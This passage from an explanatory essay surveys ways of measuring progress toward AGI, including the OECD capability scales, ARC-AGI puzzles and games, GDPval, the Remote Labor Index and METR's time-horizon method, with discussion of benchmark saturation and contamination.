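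Chojecki (2025), in *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, uses a separate threshold for each family of abilities instead of averaging across them. A system reaches a given level only if its worst result in every family clears that family's threshold, and still does so when the tests change slightly. The top level, labelled "AGI", also requires sustained self-improvement. Burnell and colleagues' two thresholds similarly require a system to pass on all ten of their faculties. Separate thresholds can be more flexible than the lowest-score rule, because a designer can require less in some abilities than in others. But someone has to choose the numbers, and Chojecki neither supplies them nor scores any models.

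The dispute matters less for deciding whether a system is AGI than for describing how close it is. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term for a score of 100%, which a system can average only by scoring 100% in every domain. At that point, all the rules in the table give the same result. Below 100%, a score such as 57% is a count of points under one set of weights and gives little indication of how much work remains.

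### The OECD's nine scales

*Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) presents a battery in which experts assign levels instead of adding up points. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, developed it with 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists, and had 25 other researchers review the result. Each of the nine scales runs from level 1, for problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, for performance that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. The OECD describes level 5 on all nine scales as "a possible benchmark for human-level general intelligence", so a strength on one scale cannot offset a weakness on another.

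The OECD's experts rated AI as it stood in November 2024. They put it at level 3 in language; creativity; vision; and knowledge, learning and memory. They put it at level 2 in social interaction, problem solving, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), physical manipulation and robotic intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues' battery doesn't cover the last two because it deliberately leaves out bodily skills. A system confined to a computer could therefore be an AGI by their definition and still fail the OECD's.

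The OECD scales put what AI has already achieved at the bottom and what remains at the top, so level 3 out of 5 does not mean 60% of the way to human ability. The OECD says the cluster of 2s and 3s is an indirect consequence of this design. The top levels also differ greatly in difficulty. For creativity, the OECD's examples of level 5 include an internationally bestselling autobiography and a fashion style that dominates the market, which very few people ever achieve. For metacognition, the example is an assistant that finds a computer file whose name refers to an eclipse, judges whether it is the right one, and emails it to a colleague. The OECD concedes that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts.

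The OECD also differs from Hendrycks and colleagues in rating the best AI of each kind, not a single system. Its creativity rating of 3 is based on AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, while typical language models get a 2. Its problem-solving rating of 2 is based on specialised planning software. Reaching level 5 on every scale might therefore show only that a collection of separate programs covered all human abilities. That would fit Drexler's picture of general intelligence as a set of services, but not a definition that requires one system to do everything.

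The ratings are also old. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* promised an update in early 2026, but the OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030*, published in February 2026, still relied on the 2024 ratings. The scales may prove more useful for comparing AI with particular jobs than for declaring that AGI has arrived. An OECD working paper from May 2026 compares AI's level on each of the nine scales with the level each occupation requires, and finds the smallest gaps in routine information processing and administrative work.

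### Humanity's Last Exam and saturation

Any battery of fixed questions eventually saturates, meaning that leading systems score too high for the test to separate them. In R&D World's comparison of company-reported results from December 2025, two versions of GPT-5.2 had perfect scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, four of the five models listed scored between 91.9% and 93.8%. A few badly written questions could easily account for a gap that small.

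Humanity's Last Exam was an attempt to stay ahead of this. The Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, and Scale AI assembled very hard academic questions across many disciplines. The best model in the original paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025), scored 8% on the full set. In R&D World's December 2025 comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 25.2%, so the exam still separated the leading models.

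Replacing saturated tests with harder ones keeps a ranking informative, but makes new scores impossible to compare directly with old ones. When Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, replaced three older tests in its index, the top score fell from 73 to 50, The Decoder reported. No model had become worse, so a claim that AI has reached 70 on an index means little without the version number.

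Saturation doesn't show that a system is human-level, either. Humanity's Last Exam is far too hard for a well-educated adult, and no person could answer most of it, but it concentrates on a few subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, according to the University of Sydney (2026), and much of the rest is physics, biology and computer science. The university warns that a model could ace the exam and still struggle with someone's actual work. Such a model could also score zero on Hendrycks and colleagues' memory tasks.

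### Whether AI scores share a general factor

Testing a few of a person's abilities provides information about the others because human abilities are correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, to explain it. One factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across a battery. A psychologist can therefore use a dozen short tests to make a reasonable guess about abilities the tests don't cover.

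Krakauer studied whether this also works for language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. The data cover 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but more than half the scores are missing. The main analysis uses the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming.

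Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. Each of the five benchmarks was rescaled to have a variance of 1, so the total variance was 5. The first component had a variance of 4.50, or 90% of the total. By this measure, AI scores share a general factor even more strongly than human scores do.

Some of that 90% exists only because newer models are better at everything. The share fell to 77% when Krakauer subtracted the steady improvement over time. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found a share of about 66% across 591 models.

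The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the drop in the share of variation explained by the general factor, from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven released over the next six months. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies starting to specialise after a period of all training ever larger models on more data. A separate analysis with four benchmarks gives 64% for the next period, when models trained to reason at length appeared, but it covers just four models. Krakauer's statistical tests did not confirm a second factor in any of the samples large enough to check.

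Saturation could also explain part of the drop in correlations. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As scores near the maximum, chance accounts for more of the remaining difference between models, and correlations weaken even if the models are no more specialised than before.

Krakauer also reports that once the general factor is removed, most benchmarks are negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, and takes this as evidence of trade-offs between abilities. Most of that average is built into the method. The general factor weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so subtracting it makes each model's leftover scores sum to roughly zero, and positive leftovers on some tests must be offset by negative ones on others. With five benchmarks of similar variance, the average correlation must then be about −1/4, whatever the models' abilities.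 The pattern within the leftover scores is more informative. Scores on competition mathematics tend to rise and fall with those on graduate science, and scores on school arithmetic with those on programming.

A strong general factor means that models which do better on one test also do better on the others. This could be true of models that are all poor at everything, so it doesn't show general intelligence in the sense of AGI. It doesn't identify a cause either. The cause of *g* in people is still disputed, and the models in Krakauer's sample learned from overlapping collections of internet text. Ilić and Gignac preferred to describe what the models share as achievement, not intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet draws a similar distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire new ones.

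All five of Krakauer's core benchmarks also fall within the domains where GPT-5 did best. None tests hearing, vision or memory from one day to the next. A person with full marks in mathematics and literacy can almost certainly remember yesterday's conversation, so someone examining people doesn't need to check. GPT-5 had full marks in both but zero for memory storage. Human tests can still measure the abilities they directly examine in a machine, but examiners can't infer its other abilities from those results as they usually do with people, so they have to test each one separately.

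## Tests of learning an unfamiliar task

Tests of individual abilities can never cover them all, because there is always another subject or job to test. The alternative is to test how well a system learns new abilities. On this view, a system is general if it quickly learns tasks that neither its training nor its developers prepared it for, and having many existing skills is only weak evidence of generality.

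### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as an agent's ability "to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set *E*

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything observed and done so far and gives the next action.
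- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a numerical reward. A game or a maze can be an environment.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent would earn in that environment on average.
- *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
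- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weight 2^(−*K*(μ)) halves with every extra bit, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts for about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments. They favour simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the data is the best. Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess but scores very low overall, because chess is a complex environment with a tiny weight and Deep Blue earns little anywhere else. A crude program scores higher by recording which action has been rewarded after each observation and usually repeating it.

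Nobody can compute Υ, because nobody can compute *K*. To be sure that a program is the shortest one, you would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs never stop running, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure "only asymptotically computable" and look for an approximation that could serve as a practical test.

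The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. *K* also depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for any reasonable choice. But ten bits can change an environment's weight a thousandfold, which may be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents. Nobody knows the Υ of people either, so the formula doesn't provide a threshold for human-level AI.

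### Chollet's definition

Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't account for how an agent acquired its skill. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that how an agent acquires skill matters most, because developers can "buy" skill by writing their own knowledge into a program, as Deep Blue's did, or by adding training data. In Chollet's extreme case, a program stores a table of situations and suitable actions, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, the program could master any given video game and still be unable to play a different one.

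OpenAI Five, a program that plays the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. But within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who weren't champions had found ways to beat it reliably. It had also learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Like Grace, Chollet warns against treating skill as a sign of wider ability in a machine, even though it would be one in a person.

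Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Leaving out the technical detail, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

and the system's intelligence is a weighted average over tasks. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task departs from what the system and its developers could prepare for. Prior knowledge is what the system starts with, and experience is what it takes in while learning. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after 500 games and the other after five million, the first is more intelligent. One Metaculus question on AGI applies a similar idea by limiting how long a system may practise the game Montezuma's Revenge.

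The full definition measures these quantities with the same mathematics of program length, so it too can only be approximated. But Chollet does not try to cover all possible environments. He argues that human intelligence is itself specialised, since people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points but surprisingly bad at finding the longest. He would compare machines with people only on tasks that people can learn.

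*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, includes the objection that the everyday idea of intelligence is too broad to reduce to learning efficiency, though efficient learning is surely one sign of it. An employer also has little reason to care how a program acquired its skill if the job never changes. Chollet agrees that measuring skill is enough in that case. His definition matters for jobs that do change, and for claims that a system could do jobs it hasn't been tested on.

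### How an ARC puzzle works

Chollet's paper also introduced a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Here is a one-row puzzle in the same style, where R is a red cell, B is blue and a dot is empty.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B · | · · · R B · |
| Example 2 | · B · · R · | · B R · · · |
| Test | R · · B · · R | ? |

The red cell moves three places right in the first example and two places left in the second. Both moves fit a rule in which red slides towards blue until they touch, which makes the answer · · R B R · ·. Neither example had two red cells, so the solver has to extend the rule to a new case.

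Real ARC puzzles give about three examples each, on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to pick out the most common shape. To pass, the solver must choose the right size for the output grid and fill in every cell correctly. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. The rules draw only on knowledge that Chollet considers close to innate, such as the persistence of objects, small numbers and basic geometry. He acknowledges that psychologists have not settled what is innate.

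### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-3

The original 1,000 puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. Chollet had little evidence that people could solve them, only that at least one of three people with high IQs had solved each one. Programs did badly for years, and the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. During the 2024 contest the record rose from 33% to 55.5%, according to ARC Prize (2024), the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests. A breakthrough that year was test-time training, in which a program adjusts its weights while taking the test. OpenAI's o1 and o3, language models that reason at length before answering, then made progress where earlier language models had failed.

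ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle. People take about 300 seconds to solve one, up from 30 seconds in the first version, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best contest entry of 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). That December, the start-up Poetiq scored 75% on the public puzzles by adding its own software to GPT-5.2, at just under $8 per puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) put this score well above human performance. In the 2026 contest, four teams passed 85% on the private puzzles and the winner reached 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

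ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a pointer. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. The player must experiment to learn what the keys do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on harder levels. Chollet had called the lack of such experimentation a weakness of the first version.

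The number of actions stands in for experience. The score for each completed level is

(human actions ÷ AI actions)²

so a system that takes 100 actions where people take 10 earns 1%. Later levels count for more, and a cap limits the credit for beating people. Middling scores are hard to interpret. A system could get 63% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than people, or by matching people on some levels and failing the rest. Very low scores are clearer. Matching people on only the first level of every five-level game would earn 6.7%, and the best model at launch scored 0.5%.

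| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | With provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | Not reported |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal.

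ARC Prize says that humans as a group, though not necessarily any one person, can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level. The average person finished more than 20% of the games, because at least two people finished each game and six or more finished many of them. The human action count for a level is the median among the people who completed it, so it excludes those who got stuck. A model that scores 100% has therefore done better than a typical tester. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

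The score doesn't account for cost or the amount of reasoning between actions. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while people can finish most of the games in a few minutes. The same run might not meet a criterion that required AI to be cheaper than people, as the usual survey definition does.

### Memory, added software and visual input

The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores comes from the software around the model. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories to fit within the amount of text the model can read. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got beyond the first level in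 the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels with both settings on.

People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so it seems fair to let a model retain its recent reasoning. The settings are also useful for long tasks of any kind. The adapter score therefore better reflects how well the whole system learns, while the standard score is better for comparing models from different companies.

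Scores are much less informative when a model uses software written for particular games. Software that researchers designed around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of another game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on a further one. A high score on the public games can be even less informative, since the foundation has released a program that gets 100% on all 25 by replaying human moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists another system with 100% on the same games, and the foundation warns against treating any result on that leaderboard as evidence of progress towards AGI.

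Models might also fail because they misread the grid, which a person sees as a coloured picture but a model may receive as rows of numbers. The foundation takes the 97.1% result as evidence that perception was not the obstacle, since the model could win from the same kind of input once it had a good strategy. That is convincing for the game it won, but not for the one where it stayed at zero. The improvement in GPT-5.6 Sol supports the foundation's view, because the two settings changed what the model remembered, not how it perceived the grid.

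### Training aimed at the benchmark

Chollet wanted puzzles for which nobody could produce unlimited practice material. Language models have made this goal much harder to achieve. A developer can have a model invent puzzles and solve them, check the answers automatically, train the model on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The private test puzzles will then resemble ones the model has already practised.

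The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that something like this happened to the first two versions, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC's colour code does, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor ARC. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, though it doesn't show how much of its score came from that training.

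The foundation made ARC-AGI-3's private games harder than the public ones and gave them largely different mechanics. It also tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard. But a company could still generate thousands of similar games for training, and outsiders would have trouble finding out. They couldn't tell from the score either. Chollet's definition divides skill by all prior knowledge and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions a system takes during the game, so a language model's enormous training doesn't count against it.

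### Whether the puzzles separate tools from general systems

Some very narrow programs do fairly well on ARC puzzles, so a tool can clearly get a middling score. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch on only ARC puzzles. The network solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 each. A version of their method also recovers equations from data, but neither program comes close to matching people across most cognitive tasks.

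The top contest entries are harder to classify. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) compressed a general language model to run on limited hardware and added agents that write and test programs. For the games, the agents record confirmed and rejected rules in files. On the contest's public leaderboards, the system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder attributes these scores to many complementary design and training choices rather than any single component. By Chollet's reasoning, a good part of the intelligence behind the scores is therefore Frieder's.

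Low scores are also an unreliable sign that a system is a tool. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was still doing badly on ARC-AGI-3 after it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on the test, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, though both could do a wide range of other work.

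A near-perfect score on unseen games is much better evidence, if nobody built the system for those games. It shows that the system can work out unfamiliar rules and goals about as efficiently as people do, though so far only in small grid worlds and over a few minutes of play.

### Chollet's criterion

Chollet expected in 2019 that a program with human-level ability at ARC could learn a wide range of tasks from a few demonstrations. His main evidence was that people who do well on similar tests also do well at other mental work. But he called the claim "highly speculative" and said it might be as wrong as the 1970s hope that chess programs would lead to broad abilities. He also noted that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict anything outside the test. As with exam batteries, the evidence from people may not apply to machines.

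The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which lists Chollet as the benchmark's designer, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No single score could show that an AI has this ability, so the foundation uses each version of the benchmark to measure the "residual gap" between AI and people, and builds a new version when AI catches up. By this criterion, the gap closes and AGI arrives when designers can no longer find new tasks that ordinary people learn more efficiently than AI does.

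A moving test is harder to train for than a fixed exam, but nobody can say in advance what would count as passing. Designers may stop finding suitable tasks only because they have run out of ideas. The tasks could also drift away from what ordinary people can do. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test the invention of new ideas, and it is unclear whether two out of ten members of the public could do that in a short session. "Any skill" also includes surgery and running a company, which take people years to learn, whereas the foundation designed its games for sessions of about 20 minutes.

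## Tests by paid work and length of task

Somebody pays for most skills that take years to learn. A tester can therefore measure how much of the paid work people already do could be taken over by a machine, instead of inventing games.

### The employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the first AI researchers, proposed the employment test in 2005 as a replacement for the Turing test. It measures progress towards human-level AI by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer, and maid and housekeeping cleaner. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) calls the test "even more demanding" than having a robot enrol at a university and earn a degree.

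The share of jobs that machines can do depends on how jobs are counted. If every job title has equal weight, financial examiners count as much as cleaners, though far more people work as cleaners. A more serious problem is that narrow machines can raise the share, as automatic telephone exchanges did when they took over the switchboard operator's whole job. A country could in principle automate one job after another this way. Nilsson's answer was that researchers should build general-purpose systems that could learn thousands of jobs, rather than a special machine for each. With that condition, the employment test becomes partly a test of learning, like Chollet's.

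Counting the AI systems that employers use would not work well either, because adoption also depends on law, price and habit. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) point out in *GDPval* that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy after their invention. They prefer to measure the quality of a system's work directly, before employers decide whether to use it.

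### AGI as a contract term

OpenAI's 2018 charter sets a standard close to Nilsson's: outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". This standard is harder to meet than Nilsson's for any one job, because the machine has to do the job better than people, not just acceptably. But it doesn't require the machine to do every job, and it doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages.

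OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, its main commercial partner, gave the term AGI legal consequences, whereas the charter only stated OpenAI's intent. Microsoft's licence originally covered only technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. OpenAI could therefore have cut off Microsoft's access to new models by declaring that it had achieved AGI. The $100 billion threshold in the leaked documents made this harder, because it reportedly tied AGI to the profits that OpenAI's early investors could claim. A machine that could do every job would fail that test if it didn't make enough profit.

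In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would end once the panel confirmed the claim. In their announcement, the companies did not specify which tasks an AI would have to perform or how well it would have to perform them.

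This arrangement lasted six months. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes a joint statement of 27 February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it were unchanged. Under new terms announced on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause has ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone. Also in April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles for the company. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), they focus less on a future AGI and more on the present than the charter did.

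### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Unlike the contracts, GDPval produced a measurement of how well AI does paid work. To build it, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output and chose from them 44 high-earning occupations whose work is mostly digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. A task takes an expert seven hours on average.

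For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation compared a model's product with the human expert's, without being told which was which, and picked the better one or called it a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models in the original study, won or tied 47.6% of the time. A model exactly as good as the experts would score above 50% if there were any ties, because it would win as often as it lost and the ties would be added to its wins.

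The judges' verdicts were also somewhat noisy. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues admit that the style of some products revealed which model had made them. Grok, for example, occasionally mentioned its own name. Presentation also mattered a good deal, since a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its files and layouts raised its win rate by five percentage points.

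The Remote Labor Index produced a very different result that same autumn. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which had also made Humanity's Last Exam, collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and game development. AI agents received each project's brief and input files. Human evaluators compared the agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six projects (2.5%).

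| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of work | One work product | A whole freelance project |
| Average human time | 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Design, animation, architecture, games |
| Judges' question | Which product is better? | Would a client accept this? |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |

Length alone could explain much of the gap. The average project takes as long as about four GDPval tasks. If an agent had a 47.6% chance of getting each quarter of a project right, and the quarters were independent, it would get all four right about 5% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two scores measure different things and a mistake early in a project can spoil the rest. The projects also required more visual work and more kinds of software. Claude Opus 4.1's strength on GDPval was the appearance of ordinary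 office files, which doesn't help much with a building plan or a video game.

Both tests supply complete instructions and leave out conversation with the client. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that real work often includes finding out what a task requires, and they found that models did worse when the prompt contained less context.

GDPval scores have risen quickly since then. OpenAI reported 70.9% wins or ties for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The 2.5% result on the Remote Labor Index is for agents from 2025, not current ones. But a model can still do very well on benchmarks and fall short as an employee. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which lead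 Epoch's index of general capability.

Neither test could show that a system meets OpenAI's definition. Workers in GDPval's 44 occupations earn $3 trillion a year, well under half of US wages, and the occupations include no manual work, so they leave out Nilsson's cleaner. Patwardhan and colleagues' savings estimates also assume that an expert stays in charge. In their main scenario, the expert asks the model for a product, reviews it, tries again if it isn't good enough, and does the job personally if the model keeps failing. This is tool-level use, and it can be worth a lot of money even if the model succeeds far less often than an unsupervised worker would need to.

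### How METR measures a time horizon

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compare AI with people on tasks of roughly the same size. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead varies the size of the task to find where a model starts to fail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calls this point the model's time horizon.

The study began with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

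METR paid skilled professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks, and timed their attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that takes one person 30 minutes and another 120 counts as 60 minutes long. The researchers estimated the length of tasks without usable timings.

An AI agent then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success for a task of any length:

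P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the probability is 50%. Fitting the curve means choosing the *h* and β that best match the model's successes and failures. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

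The result measures task difficulty, not how long a model can keep working. An agent typically finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

### A worked example with GPT-5

METR originally gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 137 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), on LessWrong, reported its 80% horizon as 25 minutes. At 80%, success is four times as likely as failure, so (137 ÷ 25)^β must equal 4, which makes β about 0.81. With this value, the formula gives GPT-5's chance of success at any task length.

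| Time the task takes a person | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

On this curve, GPT-5's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It has a fair chance at tasks far beyond its 50% horizon, but still fails about one in 17 five-minute tasks. Its success rate reaches 99% only when tasks are about half a minute long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

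A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the user could tell in advance which third a task belonged to, the model would be much more useful than "50%" suggests.

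Whether the 50% or 80% success rate matters more depends on how long it takes to check the AI's work. METR's own programmers needed about 3.5 minutes to review an AI's solution to a problem in their code, and they could fix some of the problems themselves in only five minutes. At a 50% success rate, they would expect to review two attempts to get a good one, which takes seven minutes and is slower than fixing such a problem themselves. At 80%, the expected reviewing time is a little over four minutes, so using the AI is slightly faster. For a problem that takes a programmer all day, even a 10% success rate could be worthwhile if reviewing is that quick.

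### Results up to November 2026

The 50% horizon was about two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for o3 in 2025. Over those six years it doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizon grew at nearly the same rate but was four to six times shorter.

Models then became too capable for METR's tasks to measure reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes and a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warned in the same update that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The 80% figure is more informative because METR has many more tasks of around three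 hours than of 16 or more.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, using a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months.

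### Tasks outside software

Nearly all the tasks involve computers and code, which developers have trained models especially hard to handle, and METR acknowledges that the horizons apply only to this kind of work. In a follow-up study, it found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons themselves were of very different lengths. It expects horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model could have a horizon of a week in programming and a few minutes in another field.

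Human time also measures difficulty for a machine imperfectly. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI often fails at simple spatial problems that people solve quickly, but can do some tasks almost instantly that take people a very long time. The method works reasonably well within software because human time happens to predict failure there. Across a wider range of jobs, the curve might fit badly or not at all, and then no single horizon would describe the model.

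### Too few long tasks

The estimates for strong models depend on very few tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more. People had completed only five of those 31 in timed attempts, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Five of the 228 take 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

A model's measured horizon depends on the choice of tasks and on the statistical method. The enlarged suite raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and cut that of one GPT-4 version by 57%, although the models had not changed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that correcting a mistake in the curve-fitting lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. *How to game the METR plot* adds that many of the mid-length tasks in the original suite were cybersecurity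 contests, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on such contests.

METR's main reply is that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon, because a suite that is too easy or too hard shifts every model's horizon in the same direction. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, supports this. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between people could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

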